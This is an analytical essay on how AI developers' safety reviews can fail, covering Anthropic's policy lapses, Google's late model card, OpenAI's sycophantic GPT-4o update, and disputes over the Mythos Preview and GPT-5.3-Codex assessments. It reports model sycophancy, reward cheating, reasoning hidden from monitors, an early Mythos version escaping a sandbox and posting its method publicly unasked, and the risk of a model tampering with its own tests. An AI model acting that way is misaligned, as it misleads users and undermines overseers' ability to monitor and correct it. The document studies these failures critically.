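The lapse was probably harmless, since Anthropic had announced in advance that it would replace the tasks. One of the company's critics, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, gives this view some support. Responding to the new policy in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, he accused the company of misdescribing its autonomy threshold, but accepted that it had not crossed the threshold and that the underlying issue was "not huge". He later withdrew the accusation.

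### Missing elicitation

Some of Anthropic's evaluations lacked what it called basic elicitation techniques. Its two examples were chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, and best-of-N, which lets the model try several times and keeps the best attempt.

These techniques can change a result considerably. Suppose a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail, but an attacker who lets it try ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the outcome is clear, such as whether a program has broken into a computer.

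Leaving out such techniques generally makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. It also defeats the purpose of the test, so it is a more serious lapse than running the tests late.

Version 1 also treated under-elicitation as a serious problem. Anthropic committed to using elicitation techniques close to its best, so that it wouldn't underestimate what someone could do with a stolen model. If it learned that it had under-elicited a model already in use, and that the model could pass the evaluations, it had to stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

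Anthropic had reasons for thinking the missing techniques did little harm. It had disclosed the limitations in its internal report on the model's capabilities, and it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. It also said its methods showed that its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds.

Stein-Perlman did not believe that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. He pointed to Anthropic's earlier report on its Claude 3 Opus model, in which staff wrote that they expected they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities". Staff also informally estimated the model's chances of passing various warning lines after three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining. They gave it roughly a 30% chance of passing the line for autonomy, the same chance of passing at least one line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,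 and a 5% chance of passing the line for cyberattacks. These estimates were rough, and Anthropic had deliberately set the warning lines below the real danger point and expected to revise them. Still, the estimates show that staff thought better elicitation could change the results.

Yet Stein-Perlman thought better elicitation probably would not have pushed a model over a threshold in that round. So although he and Anthropic disagreed about how well the tests measured the model's abilities, they agreed that the decision was probably right.

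However, much of the evidence for a safe distance came from evaluations with weak elicitation. Suppose the threshold is passing 50% of the tasks, and that better elicitation would at most triple a model's score. A model that scored 5% would still be safe, because it would reach at most 15%, but one that scored 20% might reach 60%. Anthropic's admission does not give the actual distance, so readers can't tell which example is closer to the real case.

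Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by repeating the affected tests with the missing techniques. Instead, it said it would track such gaps systematically and avoid them in future. This is sensible, but it doesn't show what the earlier tests would have found with them. The lapse was probably harmless, but without a repeat or a published margin, that hasn't been shown.

### The sixfold buffer

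Anthropic could not test a model continuously during training, so it wanted its evaluations to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Version 1 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and staff test it each time its effective compute grows fourfold. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should trigger an alarm at 100 units. A model tested at 99 units would narrowly pass, but the next test, at 396, would trigger the alarm well before the model reached 600. With a threefold buffer, the tests should trigger the alarm at 200 units. A model tested at 199 would pass, and by the next test, at 796, it would already be dangerous. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests, with some margin for the time that testing takes.

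In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, staff had not designed the evaluations to establish this buffer. Anthropic said that staff could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with the techniques they had, so they relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because models were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might later need numerical predictions.

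Each test result may have been accurate. The risk was that a model might improve faster than staff expected and become dangerous before they tested it again. Rough predictions would probably be adequate as long as progress was gradual and the models were far from dangerous. The same lapse would have been much more serious if a model's ability had jumped suddenly.

The missing buffer could also have made the missing elicitation worse. In Version 1, Anthropic reasoned that it would rarely have to withdraw a model it had under-elicited, because the buffer would leave some room for error. If the tests with weak elicitation were in the domain without an established buffer, that room might not have existed. Anthropic described each lapse separately and did not say whether they overlapped, but an investigator should also ask what happens when they do.

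### The longer interval

Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. It also concluded from them that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. Version 2 extended the testing interval from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and the system under which the board approved specific evaluations in advance.

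This understandably looks bad. Staff missed a deadline by three days, and the company then gave them three more months. It also judged its own breaches to be minor, rewrote the rules, and announced all of this on the same day. A company could always claim a good record of compliance if it relaxed every rule it broke.

In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic wanted the company to present the weaker policy more apologetically, and objected that it depended on the personal judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Another participant pointed out that the old policy had not fully specified its evaluations either. The critic then retracted part of the complaint, but still thought Anthropic had weakened the link between a test result and a required response.

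Anthropic defended the longer interval in the change log for version 2, writing that the three-month interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is plausible, because a team with a deadline every three months has less time to work out how to get the best performance from a model. The longer interval might therefore help to prevent the more serious lapse.

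But a lack of time doesn't obviously explain the missing techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting can be as simple as asking the model to reason before it answers, and best-of-N mostly takes more computing power. Anthropic did not say that staff left these techniques out for lack of time. If the cause was the lack of a checklist, another three months would not have helped much, and the promise to track gaps was the more useful remedy.

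Version 2 was also stricter in some ways. Anthropic had to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, and to consider what a realistic attacker could do with fine-tuning and expert prompting. A fourfold increase in effective compute still triggered a comprehensive assessment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order one at any time. The company also promised to have outsiders review its procedural compliance about once a year, which partly addresses the complaint that it had judged itself.

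Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for now, but not once models came closer to being dangerous or progress sped up. He also wanted a firm promise to do a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, someone replying from the company's side said the policy already contained such a promise.

The longer interval was still in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the model was not different enough from Claude Opus 4 to require new evaluations under the policy, but staff ran automated tests anyway. This suggests a compromise for version 2, in which Anthropic could have required quick automated tests every three months and comprehensive ones every six. As long as the quick tests are voluntary, staff can stop running them without breaking any rule.

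The case for a longer interval was reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a three-day delay that outsiders would probably never have discovered. The case would have been more convincing if someone outside the company had first judged the lapses under the old rules. If a rule encourages rushed work, that is a good reason to change it for the next round of tests, but it does little to show whether the last round was adequate.

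### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it did not publish the results until later. It released the model on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", and within days opened it to users of the free version of its Gemini app. There was no model card, which is Google's name for its system card.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had already done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming. She said Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental, and that it intended to publish one when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch and before general availability.

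Critics complained about both the delay and the content. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told TechCrunch that the document was sparse and made it impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they managed severe risks. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking that promise. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

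Calling a release experimental fairly warns users that the product may be unreliable. The label is a weaker reason for withholding safety results, because someone seeking help with an attack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Google could reasonably have delayed the model card if it had limited the model to a small group of testers, but it had released the model to the public.

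If Google's testing was sound, the missing model card did not make its decision to release the model wrong. But the purpose of a model card is to let people outside the company check that decision, and for three weeks they had only Google's word that it had done the tests. They could not tell whether staff had elicited the model's capabilities well, or whether any result had come close to a threshold. An expert who might have spotted a mistake had nothing to examine while the model was reaching its first users.

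Google could publish the information later, but outsiders would still have gone without it for weeks. The information was also worth having. In a June 2025 technical report, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels but had set off an early warning for cyberattack capability. In March, outsiders could not tell whether the version they were using had done the same.

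The late card was therefore a material defect for anyone outside Google who had to decide whether to rely on the review, even if it was harmless to the release decision. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it published a model card at launch and a separate report on the tests under its safety framework. A company that publishes late can at least give the date staff finished each test, so readers can see whether the results existed when someone approved the release.

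## Can a review complete every step and still be defective?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The company said that staff ran the usual checks and that most of the results were good. Four days after the rollout began, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it had made ChatGPT sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company saw a risk to mental health, especially since people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier.

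### The checks OpenAI ran

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with its changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

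Staff ran offline evaluations of the combined model, using prepared sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. They also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users and with questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one.

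The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

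The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable during the switch.

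OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes gave too little detail. A user who found ChatGPT unusually supportive that weekend therefore had little reason to suspect a fault in the software.

### Where the review failed

OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made their work part of the launch process. A company can find gaps like this by checking that it has a test for each of its important rules for a model.

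OpenAI also gave the testers' warning too little weight. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed, concluding that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements. Testers talk to a model to find problems that the other tests miss, so a good score on those tests is a poor reason to dismiss what the testers found.

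The third fault was that OpenAI's rules did not formally treat bad behaviour by the model itself as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination and deception, for example, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. Sycophancy also falls outside the three kinds of ability that its safety framework tracks.

OpenAI therefore needed both a sycophancy test and a blocking rule. A test alone might not have prevented the launch, because executives could still have decided that users' enthusiasm in the A/B test mattered more than a bad result. And if OpenAI had had only the rule, staff would have had to invoke it based on a vague feeling.

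### Was the launch unreasonable at the time?

The testers' unease in April was vague, though it looks justified now. They had not identified sycophancy, and professional testers can probably find something odd about most new models. A company that held back every update that felt slightly off would release very few, and would hold back some that made its models more accurate or safer.

However, the A/B test was weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic, and staff could have worked this out beforehand. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings. Both a model that had learned to flatter people and one that had become more helpful would do well in such a test.

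Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten makes the model too agreeable. Because people like agreement, users prefer 90% of those updates to the old version, but only 60% of the others. A favourable A/B test then raises the chance that an update is too agreeable from 10% to about 14%. If testers sense something wrong with 60% of the overly agreeable updates and 20% of the others, their unease raises the chance further, to about a third.

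OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a week without abandoning the update. In that time, staff could have collected the conversations that bothered the testers and asked the researchers who studied emotional reliance to look at them. A short delay to an update of this kind would have done users little harm.

On the other hand, OpenAI knew that it could reverse the launch, and it watched the early reactions closely enough to do so within days. This makes the gamble more defensible than it would have been with a model whose published weights could not be recalled. But a rollback does not help someone who has already acted on the model's bad advice. Giving the update to everyone before finding out what had bothered the testers was a mistake, though not a reckless one, and staff could have seen that at the time.

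### Did OpenAI carry out its reforms?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to block launches based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. It would offer some updates to volunteers first in an "alpha" phase, announce even subtle changes, and explain their known limitations.

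There is good evidence that OpenAI built the missing test. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the company reported that on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time and GPT-5 less than 6%. In October 2025 OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its baseline safety testing for future models. Its researchers had been studying that subject, among others, in April, but their work had not affected launches.

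It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise about blocking launches. A published score shows that staff ran a test, but not that a bad score would have stopped the launch. OpenAI now requires a safety review, including alignment tests, before employees can use a new model for their work. This suggests that the company takes misbehaviour more seriously than it did in April 2025, although most of those tests concern matters such as bypassing security restrictions. The best proof would be a case in which OpenAI held back an update because its testers disliked it, even though its users did not.

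### Shorter tests

The original GPT-4o also had a hurried review. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to finish a new set of tests in about a week so the company could launch the model in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The company said it had not cut corners on safety, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

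In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run evaluations that had previously taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

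Both replies could be true. A computer can run thousands of automated tests overnight, so a short review may include more of them than a long one did a few years earlier. But automation does less to speed up laboratory trials with human volunteers or experts' attempts to get around a model's refusals. An outsider judging a short review would therefore want to know which tests staff dropped or cut back to finish in time.

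### Ruling out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, it could no longer tell from its tests whether the model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which means being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had to rely on staff impressions, as OpenAI did in April 2025, so it called its February 2026 determination more subjective than it would like.

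Anthropic designed a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below the threshold but not that it has crossed it. Anthropic set in advance the scores below which it could easily rule a model out. It reported that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores, so the tests no longer gave much reassurance.

The results also depended heavily on the scaffold, the software and tools around the model. On a task to make a program run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to about 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours, so changing the scaffold raised the result from just under a working day to more than a working week.

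Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with existing or near-term tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools. One internal team wrote up the evidence, another criticised it, and the company consulted outside experts. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the determination.

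This process was complete and included independent criticism. But METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found serious problems with the survey. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's later argument, based largely on the same survey, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

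The lowest answer an employee could give to the survey's most important question was that the model was unlikely to qualify within three months, defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%, although only the former is a strong reason to prepare for the model crossing the threshold.

Five of the employees did not choose that lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk. An employee who had misread the question and underrated the model did not get the same chance to correct the mistake, so the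 follow-ups could only move the result toward lower risk.

METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so it was inaccurate to report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It also thought the survey's wording might have biased people towards low answers, because one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

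METR also questioned how informative the threshold itself could be. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, it would not have fully automated the researchers' work, but progress might still become dangerously fast.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR was not fully independent, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic and Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing this criticism. But those constraints make it harder to believe that METR exaggerated the faults.

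The months of public use came after the decision to release the model, so they could not have informed it. The sign-off relied on evidence that was weak at the time, and METR's criticisms of the survey show that some of the weakness was avoidable. With almost no extra effort, Anthropic could have let employees answer with any percentage, as METR later recommended.

However, Anthropic's decision depended less on the survey than it might have. Under the policy then in force, a model that crossed the threshold needed a particular standard of security and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Opus 4.6 already met the security standard. When it launched the previous model, Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. If Opus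 4.6 had in fact crossed the threshold, Anthropic had already done much of what the policy would have required.

This is a good way to handle a question that tests can't settle. It works best when the extra safeguards are easy to add. If adding them would have delayed the launch by a year, Anthropic would have had a much stronger incentive to trust the survey.

Another weakness in the review was that staff had used Opus 4.6 itself, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. A model with dangerous goals could in principle tamper with the tests meant to reveal them. Anthropic considered this risk insignificant because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had such goals, but it warned that rushed teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. People therefore need to check these changes particularly carefully.

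### Admitted errors in the Mythos assessment

Anthropic's next major assessment contained mistakes as well as difficult judgements. On 7 April 2026 the company released Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to that point, to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned actions by the model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed a significant danger with this model, but said the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable ones.

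The easiest error to correct was a software bug. Some models can process a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but the evaluation software had limited them to 200,000. A model that sees less of its task will probably do worse, so the bug could have made models look less capable than they were. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff re-ran the affected evaluations of Opus 4.6, updated the scores and found that their earlier determinations still held. The re-run removed most of the doubt about this error, but it could not make the underlying tasks any better at ruling out that a model had reached the threshold.

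Staff also found that they had marked some successful answers to a set of hacking challenges as failures. This error too had understated what models could do, but it had little effect on the conclusions about Mythos Preview, which solved every challenge in every trial. Anthropic also no longer considers the challenges informative about its best models.

A mistake in training was more troubling. Models like Mythos Preview write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors this text for signs of bad behaviour. The company tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, because the model might then learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the monitoring less informative. But in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error let the software that scored the model see its reasoning. These episodes involved operating a computer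 through its screen, office work and a small number of science and maths tasks. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model, but thinks the error may have made Mythos Preview somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets. In one test, models try to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. When they reasoned at length, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%, though its greater general ability could explain the increase. In another test, staff replaced the model's reasoning about maths problems with a paraphrase, and it did just as well, which suggests it was not hiding information in the exact wording.

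Anthropic concluded that it had moderate confidence in its monitoring in most situations. This seems fair on the evidence, but the training error is harder to fix than the bug. Staff can re-run an evaluation in days, whereas undoing the effects of the training error might require repeating part of the training. Until they do, anyone who relies on the model's reasoning as evidence of its intentions should discount it somewhat.

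Anthropic also failed to catch every flawed training task before using it. Some tasks let a model score well by cheating, and a model that learns to cheat may behave worse elsewhere. When staff tested a key part of the system that monitors training, it caught about 90% of the known cheating methods they tried. Anthropic thought that faulty tasks might have contributed to reckless behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview, but that the main cause was accidental generalisation from training. It rated the protection from its training process as moderately strong, and relied on later tests and monitoring for the rest of its case.

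One of those later tests, a broad search for bad behaviour called an alignment audit, also had a known weakness. To check their methods, staff had trained models to misbehave and then used the audit to try to detect the problem. The audit succeeded in earlier exercises but failed in the most recent one, where the model inserted flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit did not reproduce those conditions. Anthropic's separate monitoring of models in use did catch the problem, so the company now gives more weight to monitored use, and less to the audit, when it looks for rare problems.

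Staff had already seen that a quick search could miss serious problems. In February, Anthropic gave a team 24 hours to examine an early version of Mythos Preview before employees could use it widely. The team ran about a dozen kinds of test, found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. In later use, early versions took a few dozen seriously concerning actions. In one case, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a closed test computer and report its success. It did so, and also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

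Anthropic found several reasons the 24-hour review had missed the worst behaviour. The problems were rare and tended to appear in long sessions that the automated tests could not imitate well. Only a few people had access, so they tried fewer kinds of task than the whole staff would later. The deadline also encouraged these reviewers to look for the most blatant failures. They completed the review as planned, but it was too short and narrow to support much confidence. The later assessment had stronger evidence because it drew on weeks of monitored use and because Anthropic had since changed the model's training.

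Anthropic said it had only moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt the harmful actions that most worried the company, less than it had for earlier models. It attributed the drop to the model's greater abilities and known recklessness, without mentioning the errors. Each error may well have been minor by itself, but together they weakened protections that are supposed to make up for one another. For instance, Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch rare problems that its audits miss, and the training error may have made the monitors less reliable. Anthropic would have made a better case by estimating the errors' combined effect.

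Whether a model had crossed the threshold for automated research was again a matter of judgement. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, a model now crosses it if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Mythos Preview had beaten the best human scores on the old rule-out tasks, so those tasks could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. A combined index of many benchmarks suggested that Anthropic's models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where staff divided the earlier period from the later one.

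Anthropic argued that AI had not caused this acceleration. It had interviewed the people responsible for the main advances, who said AI had not helped them significantly. Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But research also needs computing power, so Anthropic calculated that overall progress would less than double.

In a new survey, 1 of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and 4 gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Staff did not follow up with respondents this time, though they suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. Leaving the answers alone avoided the one-sided corrections that METR had criticised, but it may have left in answers from employees who had misunderstood the question.

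Anthropic relied most on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. The officer based this on employees' experience and on watching the research. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its most direct evidence that people were responsible for the recent advances came from interviews, but these concerned sensitive research that it would not publish. It gave outside reviewers more detail, and the public has to take this part of the argument on trust unless those reviewers report what they found.

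## What if the rule itself is unclear?

Anthropic published its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. By then its staff had been using the model for six weeks, and some outside companies had been using it for several weeks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic's own policy obliged it to publish sooner. The dates come from Anthropic, so the argument is about what the company had promised, and much of it depends on two phrases that the policy did not define.

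### The two deadlines

Under section 3.1 of RSP version 3.0, two kinds of event oblige Anthropic to publish something between its regular Risk Reports.

When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. The discussion can appear in the system card or elsewhere.

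The other is the internal use of an unusually risky model. The rule covers an internal model if Anthropic determines that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has 30 days from the determination to publish the same kind of discussion.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What section 3.1 may have required |
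|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 took effect, and staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview | The 30 days began, if Anthropic decided that day that the rule covered the model |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Launch partners began using the model | Immediate publication, if their access was a public deployment |
| 25 March | No discussion yet | Earliest possible end of the 30 days, by the critic's count |
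| 2 April | Version 3.1 took effect | The wording of the rule on internal models changed |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model and published the discussion | Publication, if access for a wider group was a public deployment |

### Was it a public deployment?

In ordinary English, a company has publicly deployed a model when the public can use it, and one commenter defended Anthropic on this ground. By that standard, Anthropic had not publicly deployed Mythos Preview even on 7 April, so this part of the rule did not require a discussion and Anthropic published one voluntarily. The system card gives this reading some support, because in it Anthropic wrote that it considered documenting the model important "despite the lack of general access".

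The critic thinks any use outside Anthropic should count. If so, Anthropic owed the discussion as soon as its launch partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, got the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that many partners had already been using it for several weeks, so the discussion was late by about that long.

Anthropic could also draw the line between the launch partners and the more than 40 other organisations it gave access to. The critic could think of no principled reason to draw it there. It is also unclear when those organisations got the model. If they had it before 7 April, Anthropic was late by this standard too.

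The best evidence against Anthropic is its own system card. In the section on decisions under the RSP, Anthropic quoted the public-deployment rule, stated that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed how the new model changed the risks. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if the rule did not apply.

However, Anthropic also described the rule in the card as applying when the company "releases" a model, whereas the rule itself applies when the company "publicly" deploys one. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called the partners' access a release, but in a footnote it stated that the model had not been released. These conflicting uses make it hard to tell from the card what counts as a release.

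The commenter who defended Anthropic suggested that staff might have copied the passage from an earlier system card or drafted it while they still planned a public launch. Copying is unlikely because this was Anthropic's first system card under version 3 of the policy, but the second explanation is possible.

The rule's purpose supports the critic. A published discussion lets outsiders check Anthropic's reasoning once a stronger model can affect people outside the company. The launch partners maintain software that much of the internet runs on, so a misaligned model could do a lot of damage even with few users. Anthropic may have had a good reason to wait, since the partners were using the model to find and fix security flaws and early publicity might have helped attackers. But a company that wants an exception for such cases can write one into its policy.

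Anthropic therefore probably broke the rule as it seems to have understood it, but it isn't clear that it broke the rule as an ordinary reader would understand it. It could have avoided most of the dispute by stating in the card either that the rule applied from a certain date or that it was publishing voluntarily.

### Was the extra risk significant?

The argument about the 30-day deadline is harder to settle. If "significant" means large in absolute terms, the "very low" misalignment risk that Anthropic found does not qualify, so the company had no deadline. If it means a noticeable increase over the public models, the deadline probably applied, because Anthropic rated the risk higher than for earlier models.

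The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, to analyse the question. Its answer leaned towards a violation, partly because the words "above and beyond" already make the comparison with public models, so "significant" should describe the size of the increase. The critic was not persuaded, because a significant increase can still mean one that is large in absolute terms. Anthropic's long analysis of the risk also does not show that the company thought the risk had grown significantly, since it wrote the analysis to find that out.

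Anthropic also reported that staff used the model widely in research, including in settings without frequent human involvement. That use is fairly close to the "large-scale, fully autonomous research" that automatically brings a model under the rule. The critic guessed that Anthropic would not describe its use that way and called the case for a breach "iffy".

Even if the rule did cover the model, the 30 days ran from Anthropic's determination, and version 3.0 set no date for making one. By the critic's count, Anthropic met the deadline if it made the determination on 9 March or later, and no deadline applied if it never made one.

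This gap is worse than the vagueness of "significant". The rule addresses, among other dangers, sabotage by a model in internal use, which is possible from the first day staff use it. The critic wanted Anthropic to decide before that day whether the rule covered the model. The reviewers had an obvious opportunity to record that decision during the 24-hour alignment review, so that everyone would know when the 30 days began.

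The critic also doubted that any of this matters much for catastrophic risk, and called it nitpicking except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist. A company that gets easy questions wrong may well do worse with hard ones. But a disputed definition is weaker evidence of carelessness than a forgotten step, and it isn't clear which happened here.

### What Anthropic changed

Version 3.1 took effect five days before the announcement. According to the critic, it compares an internal model's risks with those of models covered by "a prior Risk Report", not public models. The critic thought that there was no earlier report to compare Mythos Preview with, and that the new wording might therefore have excluded it. But the system card refers to an earlier Risk Report whose most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also public, so the new wording would have made little difference in this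 case.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic described version 3.1 as two clarifications and some smaller edits for style and clarity, without singling out this change. Version 3.3 changed the rules for updates on individual models, the kind of publication in dispute. Anthropic gave no reason for that change in the log and did not reply to the critic there. It revisited the rule within seven weeks of the announcement, but the log doesn't show whether the company thought it had broken the rule.

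### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The other dispute is about a safeguard, which may matter more than a publication date. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported for Fortune that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out protections that its framework required. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

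The disputed clause is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column lists the safeguards for each capability threshold. For High cybersecurity ability, these include safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the next column, which describes the risks, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its technical controls, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could compromise its ability to manage all other risks. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

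OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which did not check actions in real time, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. If the rule requires the safeguards even for models without long-range autonomy, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach.

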